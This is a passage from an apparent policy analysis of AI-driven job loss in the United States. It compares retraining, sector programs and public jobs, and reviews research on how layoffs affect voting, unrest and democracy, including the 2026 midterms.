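The largest new private effort is RAISE US, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana Governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican. It began with more than $500 million, partnerships in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and backers including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). By late October, commitments had passed $735 million, toward a goal of $1 billion over several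 years (Allen 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*).

If RAISE US spent all $735 million on average courses, it could train about 57,000 people once, and about 1,400 more of them would have jobs as a result. It plans instead to pilot new training models and incentives for companies to retrain and redeploy staff, then expand whatever works best, according to its launch statement, Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The country already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on higher education, training and unemployment insurance, with too little of it tied to results, according to the same statement. If RAISE US persuaded states to spend a small part of that money better, it could do more than its own budget would allow.

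The federal government would need to find out what works much faster than it did last time. The 1998 law that set up the training vouchers required an evaluation by 2005. According to Muhlhausen, the Bush administration ignored the deadline and awarded the contract only when it was about to leave office. The first results covered 15 months after the lottery and came out in late 2016, two years after Congress replaced the law. A pilot that enrolled people in 2027 and followed them for two years could report in 2030, after the very fast wave in the earlier example would be over.

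### Stronger programs and public jobs

Sector programs would improve these figures if they could expand, though much of their benefit is higher pay rather than more employment. The table generously assumes that they raise employment by 10 percentage points at Year Up's cost of $28,000 per person. It compares them with average courses and with public jobs at $15 an hour, based on the earlier estimate of what a job guarantee would cost. Each option gets the same $44 billion a year.

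| Use of $44 billion a year | People reached | Extra people in work | How long the extra jobs last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average courses | 3.41 million | 85,000 | Some years, with a fading gain |
| Sector programs (10-point gain assumed) | 1.58 million | 158,000 | At least five years in the best trials |
| Public jobs at $15 an hour | 0.95 million | 660,000 | As long as the government pays |

Public jobs come out far ahead in the first year, but the gains from training build up as each new class adds to those of earlier ones. After five years of steady spending, sector programs would raise employment by about 790,000 if their gains lasted, more than public jobs would. Average courses would raise it by at most 426,000.

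No one has run sector programs near that scale. Per Scholas, one of the most successful, has trained a little over 30,000 people in its history, according to America Forward's *Responding to a Rapidly-Changing Economy*. The table's 1.58 million places a year is more than fifty times that total. AEI sees a need for new methods, such as shorter routes into jobs, just to serve thousands more workers. A program with 5,000 places that doubled every year would need more than eight years to reach 1.58 million, and it would have to maintain its quality as it grew.

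In the stock equation, a job guarantee takes people out of the jobless total directly instead of raising f. It may lower f a little if they stop looking for private work while they hold a public job. In the 2 percent case with f at 2, emptying the pool of 1.7 million would take about 2.4 million places, assuming that 70 percent went to people who would otherwise be jobless. At $15 an hour, those places would cost $114 billion a year before savings. With f at 1, the government would need 4.9 million places, more than the Civil Works Administration had at its peak.

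### Ordinary hiring

These numbers are small compared with the normal movement of people between jobs. American employers hired 5.4 million people in October 2026, while 5.2 million left or lost a job. The 2 percent case adds 284,000 displaced people a month, about 5 percent of monthly hires. At today's pace of hiring, the labor market could probably absorb them, though often at lower pay.

The problem would become serious if employers also hired less. A 1 percent fall in hiring means 54,000 fewer hires a month, or about 650,000 a year, more than seven times the number that $44 billion of training would add. Between 2007 and 2009, monthly hires fell by roughly a quarter. A fall of that size today would remove about 1.3 million hires a month, nearly five times the number of people AI would displace each month in the 2 percent case.

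Not all of those missing hires would be jobs lost to the unemployed. Many hires replace someone who has moved to another firm, and when workers stop moving, employers no longer need to replace them. But those moves also open jobs for people without work. If a bookkeeper leaves for a better job and her employer replaces her with software, the firm has laid nobody off, but a displaced clerk has lost a vacancy she would have applied for.

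Central banks and legislatures therefore have a bigger role in absorbing displaced workers than training agencies do. Lower interest rates or more public spending can keep employers hiring, and a 1 percent rise in hiring would do more than any training budget now under discussion. The effect depends on how firms meet the extra demand. If they use more AI instead of more people, output would rise but f would stay the same.

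### What the sums leave out

The stock equation settles at a steady level only because everyone in it eventually finds work. If 15 percent of displaced people never worked again, the 2 percent case would leave about 510,000 more people permanently out of work each year, or 2.6 million after five years. Most would stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate would not count them.

D also leaves out new entrants, who have borne most of AI's apparent effect so far, so the number of people out of work could be well above the totals in the tables.

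Individuals also differ widely from the average f. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that almost half of the workers who may have to change occupation have no well-established route into a growing job. A financial analyst with savings may find work in three months, while a 58-year-old secretary looks for two years. Programs focused on people like the secretary could have larger effects than the averages used here, because they would spend less on people who would soon find work anyway.

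Layoffs lower spending, which lowers hiring and therefore f, but the calculations treat D and f as independent. Crowding out would shrink the gains from training and, even more, those from job-search help. The calculations also leave out pay.

Economic growth could make public jobs easier to fund. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the American economy grows by as much as 15 percent a year and reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030. Public jobs at $15 an hour for all 14 million people between jobs would then cost about $650 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of GDP. The government would have to find useful work and supervisors for them. It would also have to change its taxes, because the federal government raises most of its money from what people earn, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent in that scenario.

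## What job loss does to politics, and whether programs soften it

Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, so many people who lost a job to AI would vote before a training course could help them. Supporters of retraining and public jobs often say that these programs protect political stability as well as incomes. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by stability.

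Votes can shift to the main opposition or to parties that reject much of the existing order. Unrest covers riots, general strikes and political violence. Democratic breakdown happens when a government stops holding free elections or refuses to leave after losing one. Economists have studied votes far more than unrest or breakdown because they can match published election results with layoffs in each county.

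### How a closed office affects voting

Suppose an insurer closes an office in a small city and lays off 300 people. Some vote against the government because they are poorer. Others find work at lower pay and feel that people like them count for less than before. Shopkeepers see the city center empty out. How all these people vote depends partly on whether they blame the insurer, the governor, foreign competitors, immigrants or the company that sold the software.

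Loss of status seems to matter as well as loss of income. In *Gone For Good*, Baccini and Weymouth (2019) studied manufacturing layoffs and presidential voting from 2008 to 2016. They found that voters punished the incumbent party more when the laid-off workers were white. Loss of income alone would not explain that difference.

The political effect of job loss also depends on what people blame for it. Margalit (2011) found in *Costly Jobs* that local job losses reduced the president's vote far more when they came from foreign competition, especially offshoring, than when they had other causes. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) cite research in which workers blamed trade and immigration for their insecurity, even when automation was a likely cause.

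Some people withdraw after losing their jobs. In their 1933 study of Marienthal, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that unemployed people had far more free time and did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Parties may be able to bring such people back into politics, since S. Erdem Aytaç and colleagues found that campaign messages can mobilize people facing hardship.

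### Which way votes move

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), the best-known evidence, compared places by how heavily their industries competed with Chinese imports. It used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand. More exposed counties shifted toward the Republican presidential candidate between 2000 and 2016. In Congress, more exposed districts with white majorities tended to replace moderates with conservative Republicans, and those with non-white majorities tended to replace them with liberal Democrats.

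In an earlier note, the same economists estimated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese import competition had grown half as much. Autor and colleagues call their evidence for a realignment "strong though not definitive". One reason for caution is that people exposed to trade layoffs became more protectionist but hardly changed their votes, according to research that followed the same voters through three presidential elections.

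Robots had a similar effect in Western Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) estimated each person's exposure from the kinds of jobs similar people held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people supported the radical right more, even after adjusting for nativism and cultural traditionalism. An earlier version of the paper found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less political influence.

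American layoffs, however, have tended to help the left. Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026), in *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, collected about 85,000 notices that large employers must file before mass layoffs. They compared counties with a recent large layoff notice to similar counties in the same state. The typical case involved 206 workers, about 1.1 percent of the local labor force, and came ten months before an election.

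In the study's sample, an average county had 294 Republican and 194 Democratic voters for every 1,000 voting-age citizens. After a large layoff notice, about three fewer people per 1,000 voted Republican and two more voted Democratic. This shifted the gap between the parties by half a percent of citizens, or roughly 1 percent of votes cast, about as much as a one-point rise in local unemployment does. The effect was similar outside manufacturing, so it is more relevant to office work than research on factory towns is. The notices did not detectably change who won.

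The survey data suggest that the notices changed who voted, while hardly anyone seems to have switched parties. Turnout among Republican-leaning people fell by about 4 percentage points relative to Democratic-leaning people. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues suggest that after a layoff, Democrats remember why they want a safety net, while some Republicans are torn between wanting one and supporting their party. They stress that they could not test this interpretation.

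Sirus Dehdari found that for every 100 layoff notices to low-skilled, native-born workers in Sweden, the radical-right Sweden Democrats gained 17 to 45 votes. Early coaching from the job security councils evidently did not prevent this shift, though it may have reduced it.

How displaced workers vote may depend on which party offers them someone to blame. In 2016, Donald Trump blamed China for lost factory jobs, and the Sweden Democrats blamed immigration. No one ran a national campaign against insurers that closed offices. Stanig, quoted in PsyPost, suspects that the decline of unions also helps explain why distress in Europe pushed voters to the right.

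All these studies compare some places or people with others, so they can't detect a shock that changes votes by the same amount everywhere. AI job loss could have that effect because the whole country would read about it at once. Local studies may therefore understate the national reaction.

### Unrest and the collapse of democracies

Most evidence on unrest in rich countries concerns budget cuts. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008. These events became more common as governments cut spending, and roughly twice as common when the cuts were very deep. Tax increases had little effect. The study is therefore more relevant to the withdrawal of government support in a slump than to job loss itself.

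Argentina came closer to what people fear from AI. More than 30 people died in riots in December 2001, and the president resigned. The government began the Jefes jobs program a few months later, partly to restore order. The streets became calmer, but the economy also started to recover, so we can't tell from this one case how much the jobs contributed.

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote by about a third after financial crises. Ordinary recessions and severe non-financial shocks had no similar effect. A wave of AI layoffs would be a non-financial shock unless it also brought down banks.

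Researchers studying the collapse of democracies have to go back to the years between the world wars. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke found that far-right parties gained most where the economy had been shrinking for several years, especially in countries that had only recently become democracies. People who still have work can also endanger democracy. In Germany, according to Gary King and colleagues, the unemployed leaned toward the Communists, while the Nazis gained more from people who were struggling but still had work, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people.

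Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had collapsed by 1990. This is reassuring, though none of those richer democracies had lost office jobs as fast as some people expect to lose them to AI. The evidence supports concern about how job loss affects voting much better than it supports any forecast of democratic collapse.

### Whether money helps

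The clearest test of whether income support affects politics comes from cuts to it. After 2010 the British government cut welfare benefits, which cost the average working-age adult more than £900 a year in Blackpool but less than £200 in the City of London. Thiemo Fetzer found that support for UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union, grew more among the people and places that lost more. He estimated that without the cuts, Britain might have voted to stay in 2016, when 51.9 percent voted to leave. That estimate is less certain than the UKIP finding because it requires extra assumptions about how support for UKIP translated into votes to leave.

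Adding money seems to help only somewhat. In 2018 American farmers lost sales when other countries retaliated against Trump's tariffs, and that summer his administration announced $12 billion in aid. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) found that Republicans lost support in that November's elections in the counties most exposed to the retaliation. They also found that the aid, within a few months of being announced, had made up for part of that loss but not all of it.

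Jane Gingrich's study of automation in rich democracies is more discouraging. Workers exposed to automation moved toward the populist right, and generous social spending did little to prevent this. Countries choose their spending for many reasons, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Fetzer's. Still, it suggests that existing benefits have less political effect than benefits a government visibly adds or removes.

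In the United States, some help for laid-off workers arrives automatically. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found that payments such as unemployment insurance and food assistance rose after layoff notices, but spending on education and training assistance did not. Changes in voting accounted for almost none of the increase.

### Whether jobs and training help

Research on public jobs has found some large effects, mostly in settings very different from modern office work. Shawn Kantor, Price Fishback and John Joseph Wallis estimated that New Deal relief and public works raised long-run support for the Democrats by 2 to 2.5 percentage points in a county with average spending. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that places with more New Deal support later bought more war bonds, and their men volunteered more often and won more medals in the Second World War. Those places had not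 been unusually patriotic in the First World War, which suggests that the spending contributed.

Much of the New Deal money went to farmers, however, so these results combine the effect of jobs with the effect of cash. They also come from a catastrophe in which many people saw the government act. Voters might be less grateful to a government for a job at half their old pay.

Aditya Dasgupta, Kishore Gawande and Devesh Kapur found that India's rural job guarantee greatly reduced conflict with Maoist insurgents, but mainly in states whose officials could run the program well. Fetzer found that it also weakened the link between bad monsoons and violence. The guarantee seems to have reduced violence by providing more income when other work disappeared, which a poorly run program could not do.

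The evidence on training is the most limited. Margalit examined applications for trade assistance from 1996 to 2004 and matched layoffs with votes in more than 3,100 counties. Between 2000 and 2004, the president lost fewer votes from trade layoffs where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

This is the best evidence that adjustment programs soften a backlash, but approval brought both training and income support. The effect could have come from either one, or from a sense that the federal government had noticed the job losses. Areas with more approvals may also have had stronger unions or better state agencies. Approved workers lost earnings at first while they trained, so employment gains are unlikely to explain such an early change in votes.

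*Help for the Heartland* (2024), by a team that included Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that the 2018–19 tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected. Yet people in areas with those industries became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and to elect Republicans to Congress. These voters may have rewarded a government for taking their side. A tax on AI companies or a ban on data centers would be the comparable policy for AI, and either might win more votes than a training course that helped workers more.

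### What would be different with AI

People who lose jobs to AI may live in different places and belong to different groups from those who lost jobs to Chinese imports. News Times (2026) reports a Brookings finding that many of the counties most exposed to AI are urban and lean Democratic. If layoffs there produced more Democratic votes, many of those votes would be cast in places that Democrats already win.

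Young people, the main group affected so far, also vote less. About 28 percent of citizens aged 18 to 24 voted in the 2022 midterms, compared with about two-thirds of those over 65. But low turnout doesn't necessarily mean calm, because people can also protest. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found that people whose incomes were low for their level of education were more likely to join demonstrations and strikes. They were trying to explain the Arab Spring, so their result may not apply to unemployed graduates in the United States.

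A graduate with 200 rejected applications gets no layoff notice and doesn't know whether AI, interest rates or her own résumé is the reason. This could delay a political reaction or spread the blame across several causes.

AI does not necessarily hurt the party in power. Antoniades and colleagues studied the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and found that Democrats, who held the White House, did better in counties where demand for AI workers had risen. They attribute this to local growth, which pleased moderates and attracted educated newcomers. The estimated effect is suspiciously large, at 3.4 percentage points of the vote for an increase of only about 0.1 percent in AI's share of vacancies. The study also measures new AI jobs, so it provides little evidence about places where AI removes jobs. If voters reward growth, they would presumably punish decline.

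Colantone, quoted by Bocconi University, notes hopefully that firms adopting robots are successful and so produce money that a government could redistribute. Import competition, by contrast, destroyed whole industrial districts and left little to tax. AI companies and firms that use AI well would also have profits to tax, but taxing them would still require a political majority.

### What surveys and experiments say about AI

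Worry about AI and jobs is widespread, but it has been hard to turn into political action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, two-thirds expected AI to reduce employment and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. In the whole sample, about 43 percent said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3 percent did.

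Battiston and colleagues also showed some people a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and the statements tended to bring opposing views closer together. A party would therefore have had little reason to use the issue to rally its supporters. However, AI was much weaker in late 2024, and few voters then knew anyone who blamed it for a lost job.

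Warnings that transformative AI could arrive soon have not changed many minds either. In a study of 2,440 American adults, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that it could arrive as early as 2026 and others that it might take until 2060. Those given the shorter timelines were slightly more anxious but no more supportive of retraining or a basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

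People respond more when the threat is specific. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers watched a language model perform their most frequent task. The workers became more supportive of automation taxes and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. This fits the tariff result, because the measures that gained support targeted the cause of the threat.

Almost all the remedies that pollsters list are popular. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 74 percent support each for a job creation program and for a tax on AI companies to pay for training displaced workers. Expanded unemployment insurance got 70 percent and a basic income 59 percent. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also reports that Americans prefer a job guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss. But respondents to such polls pay nothing and have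 seen no results. The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, cautions that people haven't fully thought through what the policies would involve.

Some people may want more from a program than money. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of about 5,700 people in four countries. Among those who valued work for its own sake, people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry took a more negative view of AI's political effects. They also wanted more redistribution, so people can value work for its own sake and still support benefits.

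### The November 2026 election

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the midterms were the first American elections in which AI was a prominent issue, and that Democrats won control of Congress. Polls vary widely on how much AI contributed to that result, largely because their questions were different.

| Poll | What it measured | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
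| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers as the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Gallup, October | Data center construction as extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| Exit polls | AI data centers as a crucial or major factor | More than half |

AI mattered to many people but came first for few, since 85 percent named the economy in the AP-NORC poll. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives the Cygnal figure. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the Gallup and AP-NORC polls, and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) covers the NBC and exit polls.

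Local results were much clearer. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests related to data centers. Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. Electricity prices were the main complaint, along with water use and the environment. People in focus groups also described data centers as buildings where "nobody actually works", and young union members in Michigan told a campaign adviser that they feared for the careers they were starting.

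It is harder to show that AI cost anyone a seat in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 supporters of rapid AI development among 15 defeated House Republicans. That count is hard to interpret without the share of supporters among Republicans who kept their seats, and the scorecard behind it rates the average Republican in Congress as favorable to data centers. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising did worse than those who didn't. Young voters moved away from Republicans after 2024, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), but no evidence links that shift to AI.

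The election therefore does not test how voters react to mass job loss from AI, because none had happened. It does show that voters of both parties will act against AI companies when they have a nearby target and a yes-or-no ballot question. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* guesses that a real backlash would need unemployment to rise by about two percentage points and a widely shared belief that AI was responsible. In the earlier stock equation, unemployment rises that much when AI displaces 2 percent of the labor force a year and people take a year to find work.

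### Elections come before training pays off

In the earlier example of a very fast wave, AI eliminates 5 million jobs a year starting in January 2028, and Congress passes a law in March 2029. The table compares these dates with the election calendar.

| Election | Jobs lost by then | What the law would have delivered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | About 4 million | Nothing, because Congress has not passed it |
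| November 2030 | All 10 million | Longer benefits, job-search help and probably wage insurance. The first large training class finished in the summer, with little gain so far |
| November 2032 | All 10 million | The usual employment gain from the early training classes |

Training would look worst in November 2030, so politicians who had promised that courses would solve the problem would face voters about a year too early. By then, payments would have reached people, and public jobs might have too.

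In the United States, layoff notices affected votes about as much when they came one to two years before an election as when they came within a year. This suggests that a government can't count on voters forgetting a layoff before its remedy arrives.

### Do weak programs buy time or lose trust?

Some people argue that even a modest program buys time by showing that the government is trying. Others think a visible program that doesn't work makes people more cynical than no program at all. No one has directly tested either claim, but there is a historical case for each.

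American unions supported freer trade in 1962 partly because the law promised adjustment assistance. But officials approved no applications for years, and union leaders came to call the program "burial insurance". By the early 1970s the main union federation was backing a bill to restrict imports. Imports were also rising quickly, so the unions might have changed their position anyway.

Margalit's result, the farm aid and the tariffs favor the opposite view, because voters responded to help that was small, recent or economically useless. But the farmers got checks, and the tariffs were aimed at an opponent. A training course provides neither money nor an opponent, and it can imply that the worker is the problem.

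Participants also can't see a program's employment effect. In the earlier example, 62 of 100 trainees had jobs a year later, and 60 would have had them anyway. All 62 might credit the course, and the other 38 might feel cheated. If hiring collapsed and only 32 found work, 68 might feel cheated, even if the course still added two jobs. A program's reputation would depend mostly on hiring, so weak training would gain time in a mild shock but lose trust in a severe one.

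This favors prioritizing help that a government can deliver before the next election, which is mostly money and, where an organization already exists to run them, jobs. Ministers could still expand training, but they would do better to promise trainees an income during the course than a career afterward. The time this gains is of little use unless slower measures are also under way, such as creating care jobs, taxing AI profits or lowering interest rates so that employers start hiring again.
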